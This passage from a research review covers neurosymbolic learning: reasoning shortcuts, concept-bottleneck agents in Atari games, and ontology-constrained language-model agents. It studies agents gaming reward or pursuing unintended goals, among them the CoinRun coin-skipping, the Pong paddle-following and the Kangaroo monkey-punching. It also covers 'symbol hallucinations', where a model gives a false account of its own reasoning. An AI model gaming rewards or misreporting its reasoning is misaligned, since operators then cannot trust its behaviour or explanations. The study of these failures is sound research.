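| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for all 4s and 9s | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy maximisation and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
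| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's results, combining entropy maximisation with labels is enough to match prototypes for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, although they write that all three of the other remedies are needed. The entropy reward keeps the digits apart, and the labels then help to establish which is which. Prototypes, however, work with all three systems and need far fewer labels.

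For the same reason, an operator can sometimes correct a network after training by renaming its outputs. If the car's extractor has swapped pedestrians and red lights, a few labelled images will reveal the swap, and the operator can exchange the names. Renaming can't fix an extractor that has merged the two concepts into one output.

Marconato and colleagues compare ten remedies in their survey, and researchers have tried four of them on BDD-OIA: concept labels, prototypes, entropy maximisation and the guessed concept labels of abductive learning. All four failed the survey's standard, which requires a remedy to prevent every shortcut, although the prototypes still helped. The other six remain untested on these images.

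### Systems that flag doubtful concepts

An operator who can't remove every shortcut may still want to know which concepts to distrust. Ordinary neurosymbolic systems are little help, because they tend to assign high confidence even to wrong concepts.

The cause is often the assumption that concepts are independent given the image. This pushes training towards one confident reading when several fit equally well, as in the XOR example. An extractor that gave "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each would also give "neither" a probability of 0.25, so the car would stop with a probability of only 0.75. Emile van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that this assumption prevents systems from detecting their shortcuts under most inference layers. Engineers still use it because it makes reasoning with probabilities much faster.

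A 2024 method called bears gets around this with an ensemble of $r$ extractors. Each one assumes independence, but the training objective rewards them for reading the concepts differently while still giving correct answers. The system then averages their probabilities for whole combinations of concepts:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{r} \sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j(c \mid x).$$

If one extractor outputs "red light only" and another outputs "pedestrian only", their average gives each of these a probability of 0.5 and "neither" a probability of 0. The car still stops with certainty, but the operator can see that the system is uncertain whether the reason is a red light or a pedestrian. If both extractors recognise green lights, the average still identifies them with high confidence.

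Marconato and colleagues report that ensembles of five to ten extractors are enough in practice and flag doubtful concepts better than other standard ways of estimating uncertainty. The operator has to train all of them, however, and agreement among them doesn't prove that a concept is correct, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

Neurosymbolic diffusion models need only one extractor. They start with every concept hidden and reveal them over several steps. The extractor might first pick "red light" at random and then, given that, pick "no pedestrian". On another run, it might reveal a pedestrian first and then no red light. Each step can use the fast calculations that assume independence, but concepts in the final combination can still depend on each other. According to Marconato and colleagues, these models do at least as well as bears at matching confidence to accuracy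 and at identifying concepts in unfamiliar conditions.

Flagging a concept helps the operator decide what to label next, though it doesn't correct the concept. In the driving task, 27 remappings fit the answers. A labelled image of an empty road excludes none of them, because "go" already has only one explanation. A labelled image of a red light without pedestrians reduces the number to 9, provided the extractor treats all such images alike. A system whose confidence is low where several explanations remain will select the second image for labelling. Marconato and colleagues report that choosing labels this way corrects shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing them by an ordinary system's confidence, which is often uninformative.

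### A test on real driving images

A larger experiment on BDD-OIA could show whether remedies that need few concept labels are enough for realistic data. Researchers would train one network with all the concept labels as a reference. They would train others with labels for only 126 images, adding the untested remedies, the combinations that worked on digits, or labels chosen by an ensemble. The reference is necessary because small, hard-to-see pedestrians can also lower concept scores.

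The researchers would have to report separate scores for pedestrians and red lights, since an average over 21 concepts can hide the confusion that matters most. They could also apply the ambulance rule to the existing test images, because the concept labels show what the correct decision would be. If a network trained with few labels repeatedly matched the reference on both concepts and on the emergency decisions, remedies that use few labels would be enough for driving tasks like this one. If every such network fell well short while the reference did well, operators would need many more concept labels.

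## Whether agents built on named concepts pursue the intended goal

A wrong concept makes a classifier give wrong answers, but it can lead an agent to work for thousands of steps towards something its operator never wanted. Some researchers therefore build agents that choose their actions based on named concepts, so that a person can see and change what an agent responds to. They have tested these agents almost entirely on simple video games.

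### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

The best-known example of an agent learning the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

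In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal. In the coin example, the reward was correct, but "reach the coin" and "move right" earned the same reward on every training level, much as red lights and pedestrians require the same action from the car.

To separate this from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. Either the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, or it is following some fixed procedure $d$ without a goal:

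$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward function or procedure. The goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a grid small enough to calculate both probabilities, one agent walked to the place where its goal used to be, and its path was about eight million times more likely if it was pursuing a goal than if it was following a procedure with no goal. Another agent got stuck when its starting point changed, and a procedure with no goal explained its path better.

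It isn't always obvious which goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour. The CoinRun agent had no single wrong goal, because two of its parts had learned different things. One part estimates future reward, and its estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. The other part chooses the actions, and when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. An operator who had looked only at the estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

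More varied training can prevent the failure without named concepts. The CoinRun agents improved greatly when just 2% of their training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents could handle coins anywhere if the training coins were spread over the last 20% of the level. But the operator has to know that the coin's position is the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin after further training on levels with moved coins and no reward information, though someone still has to supply the altered levels.

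### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the final score runs from −21 to 21. Deep networks play it almost perfectly, but Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents can play this well by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. For years before that, researchers had no reason to suspect a problem.

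This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. In a long sample of random play, the vertical positions of the paddle and ball had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle easier to follow than the ball.

Researchers usually inspect such an agent with an importance map, which highlights the parts of the screen that affect its decision. The maps for Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a good player, but they didn't show what the agent used each object for.

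Delfosse and colleagues therefore altered the game. When the opponent played as usual but was invisible, the deep agents did no better than random play. In another version, the opponent stood still after returning the ball until the agent had hit it back. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that the score of an agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, fell from 18 to −15 against this "lazy" opponent, which should be easier to beat.

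### Objects, relations and decision rules

The shortcut came to light because Delfosse and colleagues had built agents whose decisions a person can read. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents extend the concept bottleneck from single objects to relations between objects. A decision passes through three layers:

1. The object layer turns the last few frames into a list of objects. Each has a class, such as "ball", a current and a previous position, a size and a colour.
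2. The relation layer applies functions that people have written, such as the distance between two objects along each axis, or an object's speed.
3. The action layer chooses a move from these values. A small neural network first learns to do this from reward, and software then converts it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In a skiing game, for example, the tree asks whether the player's horizontal distance from the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

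The relations matter mainly for the agents that use a decision tree. Without them, these agents did worse in six of nine games, while versions that kept the neural network did noticeably worse in only one. A neural network can work out distances from positions by itself, which a decision tree can't easily do.

In Pong, the tree based its decisions on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Its concepts were all correct, including "enemy", which stood for the opponent's paddle, but the agent was wrong to rely on that one. When the opponent became invisible, the readable agent failed as badly as the deep ones. An operator can therefore solve the grounding problem completely and still get an agent with the wrong goal.

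The researchers then deleted the opponent from the list of objects. The agent trained without it scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before the deletion, and could also play against an invisible opponent. It didn't need to see the opponent because it could win with steep shots that are hard to return.

In a separate experiment, Delfosse and colleagues kept the opponent concept instead of deleting it, and added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Those agents didn't rely on the opponent either.

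### Scores in the other games

Delfosse and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on nine Atari games. "Guided" agents are concept agents for which the researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Random play | Human | Deep network | Concepts | Concepts, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 102 | 107 | 137 |
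| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 90 | 97 | 69 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,336 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.3 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The researchers conclude that their agents do at least as well as deep networks in every game. This is roughly true of the unguided agents, but guidance made the Boxing agent clearly worse. For that game, the researchers had removed the objects' previous positions from the agent's input, so it could no longer tell how its opponent was moving, which may explain the drop.

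The deep networks in this comparison also trained on only 20 million frames and scored far below their best. A PPO agent that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues trained on 200 million frames scored 13,525 in Kangaroo. The table is good evidence that agents built on named concepts can learn these games, but it doesn't show that they match the strongest networks.

In the game Kangaroo, an agent can score highly without doing what the designers intended. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top of the screen to rescue her joey, but she can earn more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. Because the reward is wrong, even an agent that learns it perfectly will neglect the joey. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for climbing and for moving the right way along each platform, and the guided agents then completed the level. The deep networks didn't get this extra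 reward, so the result is weak evidence about whether concepts made the difference.

Concepts did make such rewards easy to write, but an operator can still use clear concepts to reward the wrong behavior. In Skiing, the researchers first added a reward based on the player's horizontal distance from the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. Adding a reward for speed fixed this. The guided agent scored −6,530, which is about 83% of the way from random play to the human score.

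### When the agent has to find the objects itself

In these experiments, software read the objects and their positions from the game's memory, almost without error, so the agents didn't have to recognise them. A robot or a car would need a detector that works from images.

Delfosse and colleagues simulated a worse detector that had a 5% chance of missing an object and shifted positions by random errors with a standard deviation of three pixels. Agents with a neural action layer learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. But these errors were random, unlike those of a detector that has learned the wrong concept. They also cite earlier work in which already trained agents performed worse when a detector trained without labels replaced their memory reader.

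Some useful information doesn't fit into a list of objects. To play Ms. Pac-Man, for example, an agent needs to know the layout of the maze, which the object and relation layers don't represent.

### Tests on simplified games

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues alter games by making them easier or changing details that shouldn't matter, so that an agent's failure doesn't just mean the new version was harder. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played an altered version. They did better in the altered version of 13 games, slightly worse in one, and clearly worse only in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

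Deep networks usually got much worse. The table compares PPO with IMPALA, another learning algorithm, which used a more complex network.

| Change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

The Kangaroo agents scored nothing once there were no monkeys to punch, even though the way to the joey was now safe.

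Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents lost the least overall, about 20% of their human-normalised score, and lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. This is the best evidence that structure itself helps an agent behave sensibly in new conditions. But part of the advantage comes from the perfect detector, which reads a boxer's position from the game's memory and so is unaffected when he is painted red. A detector that works from images might no longer recognise him.

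Most changes to how a game works still caused large drops in performance, and Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues conclude that dividing a scene into objects isn't enough. IMPALA's results in Pong and Freeway show that an agent without named concepts can sometimes handle a change that makes other deep networks fail.

### Learning what "left" means

People wrote the relation functions in all these agents, and a function that suits one game may not suit another. In Kangaroo, a player is "left of the ladder" only when on the same platform as the ladder, but in Seaquest, a submarine game, "left of the diver" is true at any depth. In *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns the meanings of such relations by playing.

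Their agent follows logical rules such as "if the player is left of a ladder, go right". A small neural network decides how true "left of" is, given the distance between two objects as a fraction of the screen's width $W$ and height $H$:

$$v\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{W}, \frac{y_1 - y_2}{H}\right) \in [0, 1].$$

The agent could learn $v$ from reward alone, but Shindo and colleagues warn that it might then swap "left" and "right". This worry seems overstated for the rule above, since a full swap would send the player away from the ladder and earn no reward. A more likely problem is that rewards are rare, so the agent gets little feedback until its concepts are nearly right.

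To give it a better start, the researchers ask a large language model to write a short program $g$ that defines "left of" in general terms. During training, they compare $v$ with $g$ at every point of a 49-by-49 grid of possible distances. The alignment loss $L_{\text{CA}}$ is the average, over all grid points and all spatial concepts, of

$$-\big[\, g \ln v + (1 - g) \ln(1 - v) \,\big].$$

If the language model's definition gives 0.9 at some point and the agent's concept gives 0.2, the loss there is 1.47. If the agent also gives 0.9, it falls to 0.33. The full training loss is

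$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \Big(1 - \gamma \frac{t}{T}\Big)\, c\, L_{\text{CA}},$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary loss for learning from reward, $c$ sets the weight of the definition, and $t$ is the current step out of $T$. With $\gamma = 1$, the definition's influence fades to nothing by the end, so reward has the final say.

The agents first learned their concepts in simplified games without enemies, where only the rules chose the actions. These are the average scores:

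| Source of the spatial concepts | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None (deep network) | 1,045 | 453 |
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GPT-4o's definitions, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's definitions, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3,625 | 981 |

Combining the reward with the definitions gave a large benefit in only one of the three games, Kangaroo, where neither was enough alone but the two together nearly matched the experts. In Seaquest, the agent did just as well from reward alone, and in Skiing, the unchanged definitions did about as well as GRAIL.

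In Kangaroo, agents reached more goals as their concepts moved away from the language model's definitions. This makes sense if a generic definition is only a starting point. In Skiing, for example, "left of the flag" came to include the area uphill of the flag, because a skier has to steer before reaching it. So an operator can't judge a learned concept by how closely it matches the generic definition.

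Some concepts remained wrong in Kangaroo. "Left of the ladder" was sometimes true near a ladder on a different platform, and "on the ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top gives such a large reward. This happened mostly when $c$ was too low. The reward had changed the word's meaning, which is a serious drawback if an operator wants to read the agent's rules.

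Shindo and colleagues then froze the concepts, brought back the enemies and let a neural network share control with the rules. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest score, 8,155, but it reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for the agent with expert concepts. In Seaquest, the agent with expert concepts had the highest score, 4,706, but it never rescued all the divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o did so 1.05 times per game. Compared with expert concepts, learned concepts brought the agent closer to the intended goal in Seaquest and further from it in Kangaroo.

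### Structure or inspection

All of these agents act in small worlds with a few kinds of object. Even for GRAIL, people supplied the list of concepts and the memory reader. The three studies of concept agents and simplified games come from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Darmstadt, so independent replications would be valuable.

In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automate part of the experts' work. Their algorithm starts from a list of candidates and keeps a concept if the agent would otherwise confuse situations that call for different actions. They report that it recovers sets of concepts chosen by hand, and that the resulting agents do as well or better. The algorithm might not have helped in Pong, because the ball and the opponent's paddle move together so closely that either is nearly enough to choose the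 right action, and the criterion doesn't favour the ball.

The Pong result suggests that inspection helped more than structure did. The concept agent learned the same shortcut as the deep networks and failed the same test. It improved only after someone read its decision tree, recognised the problem and deleted the opponent from its inputs. An engineer who knew about the shortcut could also paint over the opponent in a deep network's training images.

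Researchers could test this by training deep networks and concept agents, each with the opponent either visible or hidden, and playing them all against lazy and invisible opponents. Every agent would need the same rewards and amount of training, and the concept agents would have to find objects from pixels. If hiding the opponent helped the deep networks as much as the concept agents, the benefit would come from knowing about the shortcut. If the concept agents still did better, especially after changes that nobody had prepared for, the structure itself would explain the advantage.

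Whether named concepts help people find shortcuts needs a separate test. The researchers could plant shortcuts in unfamiliar games and ask people who don't know about the shortcuts to look for faults. Some people would get decision trees, some would get importance maps, and the rest could only watch the agents play altered versions of the games. If the people with decision trees found more shortcuts, or found them sooner, named concepts would be useful for inspection even if they didn't by themselves improve the agents' behavior.

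## Whether structured knowledge works with large pretrained models

Most of the systems described so far learned their concepts from a game or a few thousand images. Many operators now start from a large pretrained model, which has learned from a huge collection of text or pictures. They use the model to label concepts for a smaller network, or they build named concepts into a language model, or they combine a language model with written definitions and rules.

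### Concept labels from a vision-language model

A label-free concept bottleneck gets its concept labels from a vision-language model, a network that has learned to match pictures with text. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe the usual construction:

1. The operator describes each concept in words, or asks a language model to suggest a list. The vision-language model then scores every training image for every concept.
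2. A concept extractor learns to reproduce these scores. Some designs skip this step and run the vision-language model every time they need an answer.
3. A simple linear layer learns to predict the answer from the concepts. It usually has a penalty that keeps the number of concepts in each explanation small.

Many designs get their scores from CLIP, which turns both an image $x$ and a description $t_j$ into vectors. The score for concept $j$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

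$$c_j = \frac{E_X(x) \cdot E_T(t_j)}{\lVert E_X(x) \rVert \, \lVert E_T(t_j) \rVert}.$$

This measures how well the whole picture fits the phrase, so a picture of an empty crossing might still score highly for "pedestrian". Other designs query a model about whether the concept is present, or use a detector to draw a box around it.

### How accurate the labels are

Debole's team compared labels from three models with existing human labels for images of computer-rendered shapes, celebrity faces and birds. The table gives precision (how often the model is right when it reports a concept) and recall (how often the model finds a concept when it is present).

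| Labelling model | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

Surprisingly, the models did worst on the simplest pictures, which are rendered scenes of objects in various shapes and colours. Debole and colleagues suspect that these scenes look too different from the pictures in the models' training data. They didn't test larger models, which designers of such bottlenecks rarely use because of the cost. Newer models may also label much better.

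The researchers then trained bottleneck models on labels from different sources. They hadn't invented any of the label-free designs in this table:

| Source of labels | Shapes: answers | Shapes: concepts | Faces: answers | Faces: concepts | Birds: answers | Birds: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
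| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The paper scores answers with F1 and concepts with its own version of the area under the ROC curve. Random guessing normally gives an area of 0.5, so values below that are hard to interpret, and I would rely only on large differences between scores.

The CLIP version got almost every answer right on shapes and faces, even though its concepts were poor. On faces, an operator who checked only the answers would have preferred it to the version with human labels. Its concepts also leaked extra information about the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage on faces was 0.53 with CLIP's labels and 0.92 with Grounding DINO's. But it was 0.41 even with human labels, so better labels wouldn't remove the problem.

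The results on birds show that the approach can work. Grounding DINO's labels nearly matched the human ones, and the resulting model had a concept score of 0.79 and a leakage of only 0.02. Because label quality varies so much between tasks, an operator has to check a sample by hand before relying on the labels. Debole and colleagues suggest asking people to label the concepts that the pretrained model labels badly.

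A long list of concepts can also hide the problem. In their original tests, some label-free bottlenecks used up to ten thousand concepts suggested by a language model and classified birds more accurately than they did in this comparison, which allowed only 112. Debole and colleagues suspect that a long list improves accuracy by letting more information through, even if many of the concepts mean nothing.

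*Bongard in Wonderland* (2024) tested vision-language models on puzzles that ask what distinguishes one group of simple drawings from another. All eight reported accuracies were 100% on one puzzle but ranged from 50% to 67% on another. Marconato and colleagues cite this work and the comparison by Debole's team as evidence that pretrained models can miss basic visual concepts. Both used models that are now old, but the study of odd-one-out choices found that larger models from 2025 still grouped pictures differently from people.

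### Named concepts inside a language model

A language model computes long lists of numbers from the text so far and uses them to predict the next word. In a concept bottleneck language model, these lists pass through a layer where many of the numbers stand for named concepts. No list of concepts covers everything that fluent writing requires, so designers usually add unnamed numbers to the layer. The model can then store information about a named concept in the unnamed numbers, where the operator can't see or change it. In 2024, Chung-En Sun and colleagues tried to prevent this by training a classifier to detect the named concepts in the unnamed numbers, and training the language model to make that classifier fail.

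*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model with both named concepts, which it learns from labels, and others that it discovers during training. It learns a vector $K_c$ for each concept and uses these vectors to form its predictions. To steer the text towards a concept, the operator adds a multiple of

$$e_c = \frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c \rVert}$$

to the model's internal state. In a simplified case with one internal state $h$ and a linear output layer $W$, the scores of the possible next words become

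$$W(h + \gamma e_c) = Wh + \gamma W e_c.$$

A positive $\gamma$ makes words related to the concept more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The same $\gamma$ has a larger effect for some concepts than others, so the method adjusts the strength for each concept, and the operator has only one overall setting to choose.

This has an advantage over concept activation vectors, which researchers fit after training and which the network may not use. Here the model itself relies on $K_c$, but $K_c$ may still not match its name, since the same vector could also carry related information. The paper's claim that other existing models can't be steered without prompts is too strong, because engineers already steer ordinary language models by adding vectors to their internal states.

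*Steerable by Design* (2026) compares a model built for steering with two alternatives, such added vectors and light retraining. The operator describes a concept in words, for example "terms related to connections in electrical circuits". The main test uses 100 concepts that the researchers kept out of the model's training, each paired with ten unrelated instructions. A good reply has to follow the instruction and reflect the concept. A language model scores the replies, and the same model wrote the 144 examples per concept that the competing methods learn from, so its quirks could affect both. Because the scores rate only the text, they don't show whether the model's internal concept has the intended meaning.

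The concepts come from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who found that prompting steered ordinary models better than any internal method they tested. An operator who only wants to change a text's style or topic therefore has little reason to look for a concept inside the model.

Correcting mistakes is a harder test. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model with 8.4 billion parameters and 33,732 supervised medical concepts. A researcher can replace the model's value for a concept at any step, much as a radiologist can delete a bone spur in a bottleneck model for X-rays. The paper also looks for the relevant information inside an ordinary model of similar size, Qwen 2.5 7B. According to its title, such methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". Larger models might respond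 differently, but the result suggests that an operator who can read a concept may not be able to use it to fix an answer.

### Three places where an ontology can act

An ontology is a formal description of the things in some field, with their definitions, kinds and relations. A company can write one for its business and apply it to a language-model agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, distinguish three points at which it can act:

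- What the model reads. Software adds the relevant definitions to the prompt and hides tools that belong to other fields.
- How the agent works. The software can require a person's approval before a sensitive action, or pass a doubtful case to a supervisor.
- What the model outputs. A checker compares the finished answer with the definitions and rejects contradictions.

Their own platform does the first and part of the second. They propose the third but haven't built it. In their proposal, an answer $a$ is valid under an ontology $O$ if the ontology doesn't imply that it is false:

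$$\text{valid}(a, O) \iff O \not\models \neg a.$$

This rule would let many false answers through. An insurer's "combined ratio" is its claims and expenses as a share of the premiums it earns. If an agent reports 95% for a company whose real ratio is 104%, the answer contradicts nothing in a general ontology of insurance. To catch the error, the checker would also need the company's accounts.

### The enterprise-agent evaluation

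Tuan and Sanyal tested the platform on 50 tasks in five industries, two of them Vietnamese. They used three language models and repeated each task three times under four conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. These are the average scores for the main model, Claude Sonnet 4:

| Industry | No added knowledge | Plain text | Ontology | Ontology and quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
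| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The ontology clearly helped compared with no added knowledge, especially in Vietnam, where the model had probably learned less about local regulations. Eight plain paragraphs per industry, drawn from the same documents, helped slightly more on average, though the differences weren't statistically significant for this model. With one of the other models, Gemma 4, the ontology was significantly better than plain text at keeping the agent to its assigned role. Tuan and Sanyal argue that an ontology also allows automatic checks that plain text doesn't, but they haven't built the checks on outputs.

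Their data also suggest that extra definitions can do harm. On a question about the combined ratio, the score fell from 0.81 without the ontology to about 0.50 with it. The researchers think the definitions crowded out knowledge the model already had. Another example, a question about security standards for card payments, is less convincing. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.42 with the ontology, but it was 0.89 with the ontology and the quality check. Because the quality check graded answers without changing them, the gap between 0.42 and 0.89 must come from random variation between runs or from the scoring.

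The evaluation has other weaknesses. Tuan developed the platform, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded every answer, including its own. The correct answers came from the same ontology that the agents had read, so an agent could score well by repeating it. The scores measure only outputs, so they don't show whether the model's concept of a combined ratio changed.

### OntoAct

In *OntoAct*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) built an agent with the kind of check that the enterprise platform lacks. They tested it mainly on their own benchmark, which uses the factory-building game Factorio. The agent takes over a plant with a hidden fault and a file of old maintenance records. It has a limited number of turns to inspect machines, replace them or refill stores.

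Their principle is "the LLM proposes, the ontology verifies", where LLM stands for large language model:

1. The researchers define in advance what kinds of thing, relation and rule the ontology may contain.
2. The language model reads the old records and proposes general rules, citing the records behind each one. Software admits a rule only if it has a permitted form, cites real records and passes further tests for its type.
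3. During the task, software turns each observation into facts. The language model proposes an explanation of the fault and an action.
4. Software marks each condition of the explanation as true, false or unknown. One false condition refutes the explanation, and all of them must be true to confirm it.

For example, a rule might say that a machine stops when the store that supplies it is empty. If a machine has stopped but the agent hasn't opened its store, whether the store is empty is unknown. The software then blocks the refill, because a repair needs a confirmed explanation, and tells the language model which reading is missing. The agent can look inside the store without a confirmed explanation.

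The strongest competing agent also learned rules from experience but kept them as ordinary sentences. Both agents used the language model GPT-5.6 Luna with extended reasoning switched off.

| Plants | Faults | Repaired: OntoAct | Repaired: competitor | Failed repairs per task: OntoAct | Failed repairs per task: competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 28 | 79% | 64% | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Medium | 36 | 83% | 67% | 2.4 | 11.9 |
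| Large | 40 | 90% | 65% | 1.6 | 17.8 |

OntoAct's advantage was greatest when the agent had to combine several records. For example, if one record shows that machine B stopped after A failed, and another shows that C stopped after B failed, a fault at C could start at A. In large plants, OntoAct repaired 14 of 17 such faults and the competitor repaired 4. When the agent had to rule out known causes, the competitor repaired all 12 faults and OntoAct repaired 11. With a stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, OntoAct repaired every fault in the medium plants.

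The results were similar on two benchmarks by other researchers. In Mars, a survival game with altered rules, OntoAct scored 15.9% on average, compared with 10.6% for the next best agent. But with all three kinds of alteration combined, it scored only 1.3%, slightly less than a simple agent without learned rules. It completed 132 of 134 simulated household tasks, compared with 129 for another agent that checks its actions against rules, and needed fewer than half as many calls to the language model.

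Lee and colleagues examined resource requirements in Mars, such as the materials an action needs, that both OntoAct and the competitor had learned correctly. OntoAct's language model had access to these requirements, yet 70 of its 245 first proposals violated them. The software redirected all 70 before the agent acted, whereas the competitor carried out 20 violations in 107 commands. The improvement therefore came from the ontology changing what the agent did, even though the language model still often proposed actions that broke the rules.

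These are good results for the design, though its inventors ran the tests and adapted the competing methods themselves. One competitor repaired none of the 104 faults, so it may have been a poor fit for the benchmark. The simulator also reported its readings as text, so the agent didn't have to recognise anything in an image. Lee and colleagues counted repairs, explanations and actions but didn't examine the language model's concepts.

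### Reasoning shortcuts in language models

Pretraining may prevent some reasoning shortcuts. A model trained to match millions of pictures with their captions can't easily merge pedestrians with red lights, because the captions mention them separately. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to work like two known remedies, labelling the concepts and training on several tasks at once. They don't know how much it helps, and the poor labels for simple shapes are a reason for caution.

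An operator can also use a pretrained model without training an extractor. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein and Naik (2025) propose prompting the model for the symbols and leaving the reasoning to a program. They argue that training a new network for each task leads to poor generalisation, and that using a pretrained model avoids this.

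However, the same line of work found what it calls symbol hallucinations. A language model that has to name the concepts and write the program can invent symbols that don't match the input and still get the right answer. Suppose it sees a 4 and a 5 and has to add them. It might work out the answer 9 directly, then report the digits as 3 and 6 and write a program that adds them. The program would produce the correct sum but give a false explanation of it.

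This resembles a reasoning shortcut, but it has a different cause. In the driving example, a fixed rule allows several readings of the concepts, and researchers can count them. A prompted language model can choose new concepts and a new program for every question, so the counting formula doesn't directly apply. Marconato and colleagues therefore leave open whether language models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and expect the theory to need extending.

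Researchers on question answering use the same term for a related failure. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a question that asks where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born, and mentions that the city is in the Orange Free State. A model should first identify Tolkien and then find his birthplace, Bloemfontein. But it could also pick Bloemfontein because the text links it to the Orange Free State. Yichen Jiang and Mohit Bansal found in 2019 that models trained on certain sets of such questions often matched keywords in this way. The concepts may all be correct here while the rule that connects them is wrong. This resembles the joint shortcuts of networks that learn their own rules, though nobody has worked out the connection in detail.

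### Testing whether an ontology changes what a term means

An agent that reads a definition may repeat it correctly and still make decisions using the old meaning. To test for this, researchers could write two ontologies that differ only in their definition of the combined ratio. The first would use the usual definition, and the second would also count dividends the insurer pays to its policyholders. Both would require prices to rise if the ratio is above 100%.

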